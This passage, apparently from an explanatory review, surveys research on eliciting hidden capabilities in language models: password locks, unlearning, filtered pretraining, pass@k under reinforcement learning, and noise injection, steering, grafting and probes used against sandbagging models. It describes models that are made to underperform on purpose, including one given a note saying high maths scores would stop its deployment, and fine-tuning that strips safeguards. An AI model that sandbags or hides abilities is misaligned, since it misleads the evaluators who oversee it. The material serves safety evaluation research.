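Other hidden abilities may not return after only four examples. A password lock can follow one simple rule about a phrase. The researchers had also trained most of their models to do the task especially well before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. An ability that a model picked up in pretraining and never uses might take far more training to bring out. Learning a task from four examples is therefore some evidence that a model could already do it, but needing four thousand is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

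### Forgotten or never learned

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may have lost the facts, or the facts may still be in its weights. A common test is to measure how much retraining brings the answers back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this measurement has no baseline. If the answers return after 200 steps, we don't know whether a model without the facts would have needed more. And if the retraining includes the facts, it may teach them again.

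Their solution is to divide the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing the facts in one group doesn't help in guessing those in the other. For example, knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help in guessing when a particular battle took place. They then retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must already have been in the weights.

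They also define what it would mean for a fact to be gone. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should have been no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. In symbols:

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the true answer, *θ* is the weights before unlearning, *U*(*θ*) is the weights afterwards, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the second group of facts as a rough substitute.

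"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model away from the right answers, another disrupts its activations on the subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The study then retrained each resulting model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of major twentieth-century events, the retrained models regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with all three methods.

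Slightly less knowledge came back than the 88% suggests, because a model that knows nothing can still get 25% on four-choice questions by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost everything would still have 31% of the original's accuracy (25/80). A model with 88% of the original's accuracy would score 70.4%, which is about 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. That is still a large share of the knowledge the model was supposed to have lost.

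Deeb and Roger also checked how much a model learns from the retraining alone. They invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never been trained on these birthdays and trained it on 628 of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

In a further test, they made sure the facts were still in the model. They first taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then trained the model to hide some birthdays but not others by changing only the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored untouched. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and it rose to 83% after retraining on a different set of hidden birthdays.

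When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on the birthdays and then tried to unlearn them, two of the three methods seemed to work. After those two, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, about what we would expect from a model with no information about the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Jain and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning usually learns a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can restore the abilities it hides. On this view, unlearning puts a wrapper around facts learned in pretraining, but it can remove facts that fine-tuning stored only in a wrapper.

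A model can also lack knowledge because its training text left it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from training text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of this training, while other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

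When the researchers fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, its safeguard quickly stopped working. The articles couldn't have supplied the missing facts, so the model's weights must have already encoded them. The same training didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

| Why the model does badly | Further training | What happened |
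|---|---|---|
| Password lock, long answers | Often one to four good examples | Most of the hidden performance returned |
| Password lock, multiple choice | A few hundred good examples | Most of the hidden performance returned |
| Unlearning of pretrained facts | 628 other facts | Accuracy returned to at least 88% of the original model's |
| Circuit breaking | Unrelated Wikipedia articles | The safeguard quickly failed |
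| Filtered pretraining data | 305 million tokens on the missing subject | The model still resisted after up to 10,000 steps |

The models and tests differ from row to row, so the rows can be compared only roughly. But the gap between four examples and 305 million tokens is too large to be due to those differences alone.

These results also expose a weakness in Harding and Sharadin's proposal. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as they used in fine-tuning, so even their very large fine-tuning run was small compared with pretraining. Teaching a model a few hundred invented birthdays takes even less training, though no model could have known them beforehand. It would be better to compare the amount of fine-tuning with the amount needed to produce the same improvement in a similar model that never had the ability.

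The filtered models answered questions about the missing subject well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. They didn't know the facts, but they could still read a technical passage and use it. Whether such a model "can answer questions about dangerous biology" therefore depends on whether someone has connected it to a search engine.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

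A similar dispute concerns how models learn to reason. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's performance in maths and programming, having it write out its reasoning and rewarding it when the final answer is right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that this mostly makes models better at choosing ways of reasoning they already had. Many people had assumed that it taught language models new ways to reason, because reinforcement learning had produced new strategies in games such as Go.

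They measured this with *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts will almost always fail when given a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

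Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on maths, programming and questions about images. The base models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

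They also found that the base models might plausibly have written the trained models' solutions already. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes rewarded paths more likely and neglects the rest, including some rare paths that would have solved other problems. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, let models solve problems that they had previously failed to solve even with many attempts.

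A correct answer among many attempts may be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 easier maths questions that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and for five of the six AIME questions they could judge. Their programming results are harder to dismiss as luck, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

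Other researchers think that reinforcement learning can do more than reveal existing capabilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two replies. The first, associated with a method called ProRL, is that longer and more carefully controlled training lets models solve problems that were out of reach. The second is that pass@k measures only whether the final answer is correct, and that reinforcement learning compares better when researchers also judge the reasoning. If a base model often reaches right answers by bad reasoning, pass@k overstates its ability and may understate the trained model's lead.

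Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary reinforcement learning has a blind spot. A common version has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group. An attempt scores *r* = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its *advantage* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (*r* − average *r* in the group) / (standard deviation of *r* in the group + a tiny constant)

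If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens about 85% of the time on a problem the model solves in 2% of attempts, and every time on a problem it can't solve. This is also why reinforcement learning worked so badly on the locked models that could hardly do any maths.

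To get around this, Cai and colleagues first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem. They chose ten problems it rarely solved and ten it had failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and ran the whole process three times. Averaged over five models and three sets of maths problems, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. With reinforcement learning alone, it was 0.5 points lower.

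They conclude that the teacher introduced new patterns of reasoning that reinforcement learning then made reliable. That may be right, but Greenblatt and colleagues showed that a handful of examples can also bring out an ability that a model already had. Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of failing all 256. A simple check would be to give the base model a hundred thousand attempts at the problems that only the trained model solved, and read any solutions it found.

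### Is a 2% success rate a capability?

If a programmer has tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, she can ask a model for 100 programs and keep one that passes. On problems that the model solves 2% of the time, she will get a working program about 87% of the time. That is reasonably reliable, but much of the reliability comes from her tests, which reject the failures. A student who has 100 proofs and no way to check them is no more likely to choose a correct one than if he had asked for only one.

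Yue and colleagues concede that even UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random, would find the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that base models succeed within about a thousand, which is few enough to run in practice. This limit is sensible for a practical test, but using it to define capability would imply that models gain capabilities whenever computing gets cheaper.

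It is better to ask why the model fails the other 98% of the time. A basketball player who shoots from the halfway line might score 2% of the time because he isn't very good at it, even though he tries to score with every shot. A forgetful man who knows the combination to a safe might also open it on only 2% of his attempts, because he dials his birthday on all the others, but the right combination works whenever he tries it.

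The player and the man with the safe have the same pass@k for every *k*. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the player tries but rarely succeeds, while the man rarely tries the thing he is good at. Training the man to use the right combination every time would reveal something he already knew, but raising the player to 60% would require improving his throw. Researchers could tell which of them a model resembles by sorting its attempts by method. A model that solves a problem by induction in 2% of its attempts, and succeeds whenever it tries induction, is like the man. One that tries induction every time but usually makes a mistake halfway through is like the player.

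### How could we tell?

The experiments suggest four signs that training has revealed an ability rather than created it: the model needs few examples, a model without the ability gains much less from the same training, the improvement extends to tasks that weren't in the training, and the trained model uses mechanisms it already had.

If a capability appears after training on only a few examples, that suggests the model already had it. This sign is the easiest to check but the least reliable by itself, because a model can also learn new facts, such as invented birthdays, from a few examples. An existing capability can also take hundreds of examples to bring out, as when a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions has been locked.

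Comparing the model with a control helps with both problems. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments include a rough control, Pythia-1B, which they trained to imitate the strong model's answers before using it as the weak model. It stayed bad at the tasks, while a locked model needed only a few good examples to do well. But Pythia-1B is also much smaller, so it may just learn more slowly. A fair control would match the original model in everything except the ability in question. To come close to this, O'Brien and colleagues had to train new models from scratch, which would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

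The third sign is strong when the tasks are independent, as with Deeb and Roger's facts, because nobody can learn one stranger's birthday by studying another's. It is weaker for skills, because practice at one often improves others. If training a model on programming also improved its maths, the training might have unlocked an ability in maths that was already there, or it might have taught the model to work more carefully. Deeb and Roger accept that, for this reason, their method doesn't suit a skill such as coding. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples of one locked skill could unlock another, even when each had its own password, but they already knew that both skills were there. If the improvement doesn't spread, that proves little, since each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network.

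Test scores can also mislead. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They removed many questions that models could answer by such tricks, but filtered models' scores still often went up after training on deliberately false biology. The false documents can't have taught the right answers, and the filtered models had seen very little about the subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. An improvement after training on text that contains no answers is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge only if the questions are hard to answer from such clues. The Wikipedia result is more convincing because the filtered models had the same training and took the same tests without improving.

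The fourth sign comes closest to what we mean by "revealed". If the model that stopped carrying at the ninth digit has a general procedure for carrying, training that switched that procedure back on would reveal the ability to add long numbers, while training that built a procedure from nothing would create the ability. To show that it was revealed, researchers would have to find the procedure in the original weights without using an alignment map so flexible that they could find almost any algorithm there. They would also have to show that the same parts of the network do the same job before and after training.

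Many cases will fall between revealing a capability and creating one. A model trained on filtered data can already read a technical passage and reason about it. If further training teaches it the missing facts, it will answer questions that it couldn't answer before. The training created only part of that ability, because the model also relies on skills it already had.

Either way, the original weights have a definite disposition to change under training. If we specify the examples, their order, the training method and every other condition, the arithmetic determines which weights will result and how the model will behave. The distinction between revealing and creating a capability matters less to a developer who plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the training. It matters more to a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers send only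 prompts, because those customers can't train the model but might find the password that unlocks a capability it already has.

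## Can a network's internal states show what its behaviour does not?

A company's own evaluators, unlike its customers, can read and change any number in a private model. They might use this access to look for a capability that no prompt has brought out. Researchers have tried four main methods.

| Method | What researchers do | What they infer if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Add small random numbers to the weights and test the model again | The noise disrupted something that was holding the model back |
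| Steering | Add a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to the activations while the model runs | The model already had the capability |
| Probing | Train a small classifier to predict something from the activations | The activations contain information about it |
| Weight analysis | Study the weights without running the model | The weights would produce a certain behaviour |

Noise injection and steering change the network, so any success they produce is strictly a success of the altered network. Probing and weight analysis don't change the network, but someone has to interpret the results.

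### Adding noise

Adding random numbers to a model's weights normally makes the model worse. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) thought models that are *sandbagging*, or performing below their capability on a test, might be an exception. If the noise disrupts whatever is lowering the score before it destroys the skill, the score should go up.

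They increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, tested the model at each step, and did this five times with different random numbers. They then calculated:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The best of about 500 scores will often beat the original score by luck, so a ratio slightly above 1 means little. For comparison, the researchers calculated the ratio for the same models when nothing was lowering their scores.

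| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | The prompt told it to | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | The prompt told it to | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school maths | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | A note about deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Researchers instructed Mistral Large to perform as well as it could, but they also had it open a developer's note which said that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. In the comparison condition, the note said that it would not be deployed if it did poorly.

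Noise could produce a ratio of 10 without revealing any knowledge, just by making the model guess. On four-choice questions, a model that answers wrongly on purpose might score 2.5%, and guessing would raise this to 25%. But the 2.5% would already be good evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model can't avoid the right answers so consistently unless something in it identifies them. The maths results are harder to explain by guessing, since those problems have no list of options.

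Noise did much worse in a later test by Le and colleagues, recovering at most 3% of the hidden performance in any of eleven password-locked models. The two teams trained their locks differently, so noise may break only some kinds of lock.

### A small blue circle

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a capability that nobody had deliberately hidden. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Early in training, the models drew something closer to one of the kinds of circle they had already seen. They learned to draw small blue circles on request with more training, but well before that, the researchers could produce them by changing the models' internal representations directly.

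Park and colleagues define a model as having this capability if it can produce the new kind of image, no matter how someone gets it to do so. A critic could object that if the researchers' change itself combined "small" with "blue", it supplied the step that the model had not yet learned. Park and colleagues hypothesise that large models may also acquire capabilities before ordinary prompts can bring them out.

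### Setting a number instead of nudging it

Steering had failed to unlock the models in *The Elicitation Game*. To steer a locked model, researchers can run it on the same questions with and without the password, average its activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, *v*, that points from "locked" to "unlocked". Ordinary steering adds some amount *a* of this direction to the activations *h*. Le and colleagues instead used *reference-grafting*, which sets the activations' position along *v* to a chosen value *t*:

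steering: new *h* = *h* + *a* · *v*

grafting: new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v* + *t* · *v*

Here *h* · *v* is the activations' current position along *v*, and *t* is their average position along *v* when the model answers honestly. Grafting changes only the activations' position along *v*.

In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Adding 40 to the locked position would bring it only to 12, and setting it to 0 would also fall short. An experimenter who tried only these changes would see almost no improvement and might conclude that steering doesn't work.

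The eleven locked models had 1.5 to 32 billion weights and answered multiple-choice science questions. Le and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method recovered.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered, lowest to highest of eleven models |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the position to 0 | 6% to 101% |
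| Adding noise to the weights | 0% to 3% |
| Grafting along a random direction | 0% to 1% |

Figures above 100% mean that a model did slightly better than it had with the password. Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the locked models released by the *Elicitation Game* team, and 44% on a third. The earlier conclusion about steering was therefore too broad for multiple-choice questions, though it may still hold for programming. On programming tasks, grafting worked well on three specialised coding models but recovered only 39% of the gap on a general one, and the researchers had built all of these locked models themselves.

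Grafting also failed on circuit-broken models, which scramble their own processing when the password is missing. On one such model, released by the *Elicitation Game* team, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at the model's scores for the answer letters. But much of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and the researchers put the real recovery at 35%.

Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough to find a good direction. A direction found with school science questions also restored performance on hazardous biology questions. However, a direction taken from a model prompted to do badly did not work on one trained to do badly. This seriously limits evaluators, who would need to see a suspect model answer honestly at least a few times before they could find a usable direction.

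### Erasing the note at the right time

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total, which it passes to the next layer. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) compares part of this total to a sticky note on an exam sheet. Early layers write "sandbag" on the note, and a later layer reads it and writes an answer on the sheet. Erasing the note too early fails because another layer writes on it again, and erasing it too late fails because the answer is already on the sheet. A graft at a single layer should therefore work only after the last layer has written on the note and before any layer has started writing the answer.

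The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which were made to sandbag by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Grafting a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. The layer where the model wrote most strongly on the "note" predicted the best layer to graft well (a correlation of 0.84), but the details did not fit as closely. In one Llama model, the writing peaked at layer 15 and the answer settled around layer 22, but grafting worked from layer 11 to layer 19. Still, the results suggest that steering can also fail because a suitable vector is added at the wrong layer.

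No single-layer graft worked on any of 15 circuit-broken models, whose layers rewrite the note and the sheet together. For these, Tan and colleagues ran the model on the password, saved what its attention layers had stored, and inserted this into runs without the password. This "context graft" recovered everything, both in these models and in those with ordinary password locks. But they also prove that the graft gives the same answers as typing the password, so it can't reveal anything that a prompt couldn't. Stored values from two wrong passwords worked equally well. By the same proof, typing those passwords should have unlocked the models too, so an evaluator might have unlocked them by guessing.

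### Networks of attention heads

An *attention head* is part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain research to study how heads work together. They recorded every head's activity on 400 questions, linked the pairs whose activity varied together most closely, and sorted the heads into communities. When the researchers prompted the models to do badly, the heads had fewer links within their communities. This happened in all four models and with all four sorting methods. The drop was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24.

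The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This raised the models' scores more than switching off the same number of random heads did on average, even when the random heads came from the same layers or had similar numbers of links. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were trying to answer correctly.

Those models were only following a prompt. On models with a trained password lock, switching off the heads added less than 1.5 points over prompting alone. A version that also trained small adjustments to the chosen heads on correct answers reached about 52% accuracy on both locked models, while fine-tuning reached between 18% and 39%. Fine-tuning had recovered nearly everything in Le and colleagues' experiments, so how well it works seems to depend on the lock and the details of the training. Niyigaba and colleagues didn't compare their method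 with steering, so their results aren't evidence for or against the earlier finding that steering fails.

In all three of these 2026 studies, researchers had made the models sandbag. They also knew how to turn the sandbagging off, and used this to find what to change or to check that the change had worked. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might not have a single direction to change or a clear way to turn the sandbagging off. When Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to hide its ability throughout a written answer, rather than in a single answer letter, grafting failed in three of four usable runs.

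### Telling two models apart by their weights

A language model can also do the analysis. In November, Kundu (*Same Fix, Different Weights*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and asked which one was *sycophantic*. Both had trained on the same questions, each with a user's unsure guess at the answer. One had learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the user's guess. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run either model.

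Claude had two attempts at each of three pairs of models and chose correctly all six times. It calculated how strongly each attention head would copy an answer label, such as "B", from the prompt to the output, and found that some late heads in one model would copy it much more strongly. It reasoned that a sycophantic model has to read the user's suggested letter and repeat it.

Claude got all six attempts right, but it named the same head in both attempts at each pair, so the attempts weren't really independent. A guesser would get all three pairs right one time in eight, compared with one in 64 for six independent attempts. GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at the same kind of task in the earlier study that Kundu set out to replicate. The comparison may be unfair to Astra, because Kundu also gave Claude the models' vocabulary and the numbers that represent each token, which made Claude's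 copying analysis possible.

The sycophantic models were also unusually easy to spot. They agreed with the user on every test question, while the "honest" models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Claude therefore had to distinguish copying from not copying, which is easier than distinguishing flattery from good judgment. Kundu also checked whether the heads Claude named paid much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads failed this check all six times, although the check could not directly test Claude's claim about copying. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named different heads, which passed all six times.

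Claude also had the information that exactly one model in each pair was sycophantic. It did worse on a more open question, when asked what sort of text three small models had trained on. It answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters.

### A probe that failed on new questions

Probes can also look better than they are. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, another small Google model, questions about cooking. The model sounded confident in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones, so its tone did not indicate whether it was right. Sadasivan trained a probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's activations at the end of each answer.

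The usual measure of such a probe is its *AUC*, or area under the curve, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose the probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gives 1.

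Sadasivan's probe got an AUC of 0.683 on parts of the original 100 answers that it had not trained on, but only 0.516 on 193 new questions. The new questions came from a different generator and were probably harder, since the model got 28.5% of them right, compared with 58% of the originals. The probe may have picked up something about the original questions rather than a general sign that an answer was correct. Sadasivan suspects that the activations at the end of an answer mainly reflect that the model has finished a long, confident reply about cooking.

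Separate probes for four dispositions, including admitting uncertainty and checking one's own work, scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on the new questions. The study used only simple linear probes and models with at most about 2.3 billion effective weights, so the results don't rule out a usable signal in larger models, or one that a more complicated probe could find.

A probe for a deliberately installed lock can do far better. Le and colleagues used their grafting direction as a probe. A direction found with school science questions detected sandbagging on hazardous subjects with an AUC of about 1, but the AUC was only 0.42 on models that sandbagged because of a different kind of training or prompt. An evaluator who tested this probe on several subjects but only one kind of lock would trust it too much.

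### When an altered network succeeds

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged but alters the computation between layers, so the steered network computes a different function from the original, as it does after noise injection. If the steered network succeeds at a task, that shows the original had the capability only if steering removed something that was suppressing it and did not add the capability itself.

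In one of Kundu's experiments, editing a network's weights gave it a skill it had completely lacked. The task was MountainCar, a standard exercise for learning programs, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. Kundu trained a network that always pushed right and never reached the flag in 1,024 attempts. Claude then suggested changes to 1.5% of its weights, and with those changes the car reached the flag every time.

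This doesn't show that the original network already contained the skill of reaching the flag. Claude used one neuron to install a textbook rule, pushing in whatever direction the car is already moving, and made it override everything else. In another experiment, Kundu gave Claude a network whose weights were all zero. Claude installed much the same rule, and its best version reached the flag every time. The blank network had no hidden skill to reveal, so the skill must have come from Claude. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether it revealed a capability or added one.

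Other edits in the same study seem to have revealed an ability the model already had. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space, scored 6.7% on a maths test. Claude raised this to as much as 58.1% with edits that changed only how the model chose its next token, which could not have taught it algebra. One edit had the same effect as raising the temperature, which alone brought the score to about 21% without any change to the weights. The others changed how likely the model was to produce the word "Wait" and the marker that ends its reasoning. Similar edits didn't help Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck repeating itself.

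As with fine-tuning, the fairest control for grafting would be a twin of the locked model that lacks only the knowledge. Researchers would give the twin the same kind of lock and repeat the whole procedure on it. On a four-choice test, the results might look like this:

| Original model, before and after | Twin without the knowledge, before and after | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 25% → 80% | 25% → 26% | The change removed a mask |
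| 25% → 80% | 25% → 78% | The change supplied the skill |
| 25% → 80% | 25% → 50% | The change supplied part of the skill |

Copying the original's vector into the twin would not be enough. The same direction might represent something different in the twin, in which case the copied vector would fail even if a suitable vector could supply the skill.

Le and colleagues did not use such a control. They compared the graft with one along a random direction, which shows that not every disturbance unlocks the model. They also applied the graft to models that already answered honestly, and it did no harm. Neither control rules out that the graft supplied the skill, especially if the honest models already scored too high to improve much.

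A better reason to doubt that it did is that the graft sets the same few numbers for every question, so it can't contain a separate answer to each one. It also unlocked the model's biology knowledge even though the researchers had found the direction using only school science. The control matters more for Niyigaba and colleagues' adjustments, which were trained on correct answers and could have picked up some of the skill from them. It matters less for noise, because random numbers contain no maths and Tice and colleagues had already measured how much a model could gain by luck when its performance wasn't being suppressed.

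If the procedure unlocked the original and did nothing for the twin, the skill must have been in the original's weights. The evaluators would then have found what they were looking for, although someone who believes that masks must be external could still deny that the locked model was *disposed* to answer correctly.

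## What does it show when every test fails to find a capability?

Suppose evaluators have tried thousands of prompts on a model, fine-tuned it, steered it and added noise to its weights, and it has never written working malware. This doesn't prove that it can't. Whether any prompt would get malware out of the model depends on its weights and background conditions, so the question can have a definite answer that the evaluators' search has missed. Nobody can try all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows.

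### The rule of three

A failed search tells us most when the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use. Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's ordinary traffic, and none of the replies contains malware. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls to 5% when:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

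Statisticians call the 3/*n* bound the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 trials, 3/*n* is 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, the evaluators would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a case, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

A rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 cases in ten million uses. To bring the limit down to one expected case in ten million uses, the evaluators would need 30 million trials with no cases.

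The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 replies, but very little evidence about any other prompt. The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones sampled. It may not hold if the chatbot becomes popular with a new group of users, or if someone deliberately tries to break the chatbot.

The rule of three limits how often a model is likely to do something, which is a propensity, but doing it under one set of conditions can be enough to show a capability. Suppose a password-locked model writes malware whenever the prompt starts with a particular five-token string. There are 10²⁵ such strings, so ordinary traffic would almost certainly never include the right one. Evaluators using the rule would correctly report a tiny rate of malware writing, even though the model could still do it.

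### Estimating what nobody has seen

Some researchers try to estimate rates that are too low to observe directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for doing this on tiny language models with one, two or four layers, which always wrote the highest-scoring token. Wu and Hilton fed the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates. For each kind of input, they then chose 256 tokens that a model would write between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

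The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which samples the inputs most likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model writes a certain token whenever the input starts with "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. If researchers make half of their inputs start with "zebra", about 500 out of 1,000 will produce the token. Each of these inputs was 500,000 times as likely as normal, so they count each success as 1/500,000. The successes add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 inputs gives the correct rate of one in a million.

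Another method doesn't require any test to succeed. The researchers record the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each set into two parts, and combine every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs they get about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and they can calculate how many of these would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false, and it did worse than importance sampling in these experiments.

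Wu and Hilton were still interested in such methods because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that produce the output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output. But the outputs behave as if they were random, so we can estimate the chance of any particular one, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, without finding an input that produces it.

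Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no successful inputs for the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero, while recombining activations tends to overestimate. They also criticise Wu and Hilton for scoring the methods on estimates adjusted using the true rates, which evaluators of a real model wouldn't know.

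Their own method estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. If one in ten sets of activations passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the overall rate is one in a million. This method was usually more accurate than the older one when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. All these experiments estimated the probabilities of single-token outputs from small models, which is much simpler than estimating how often a large model would write a working program.

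### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models. They start from the fact that a prompt can fail in a test and still have some chance of working. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, and they measure how it grows among the most dangerous prompts as the number of prompts increases. Their forecast has the form:

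−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*⁻ᵏ

*Q*(*n*) is roughly the elicitation probability we should expect from the most dangerous of *n* prompts. The researchers estimate *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous prompts in their test set. The formula comes from the statistics of extreme values and assumes that those values follow the Gumbel distribution, from which the Gumbel-max sampler's noise was also drawn.

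For example, suppose that −ln *Q*(*n*) halves every time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Chance that the most dangerous prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

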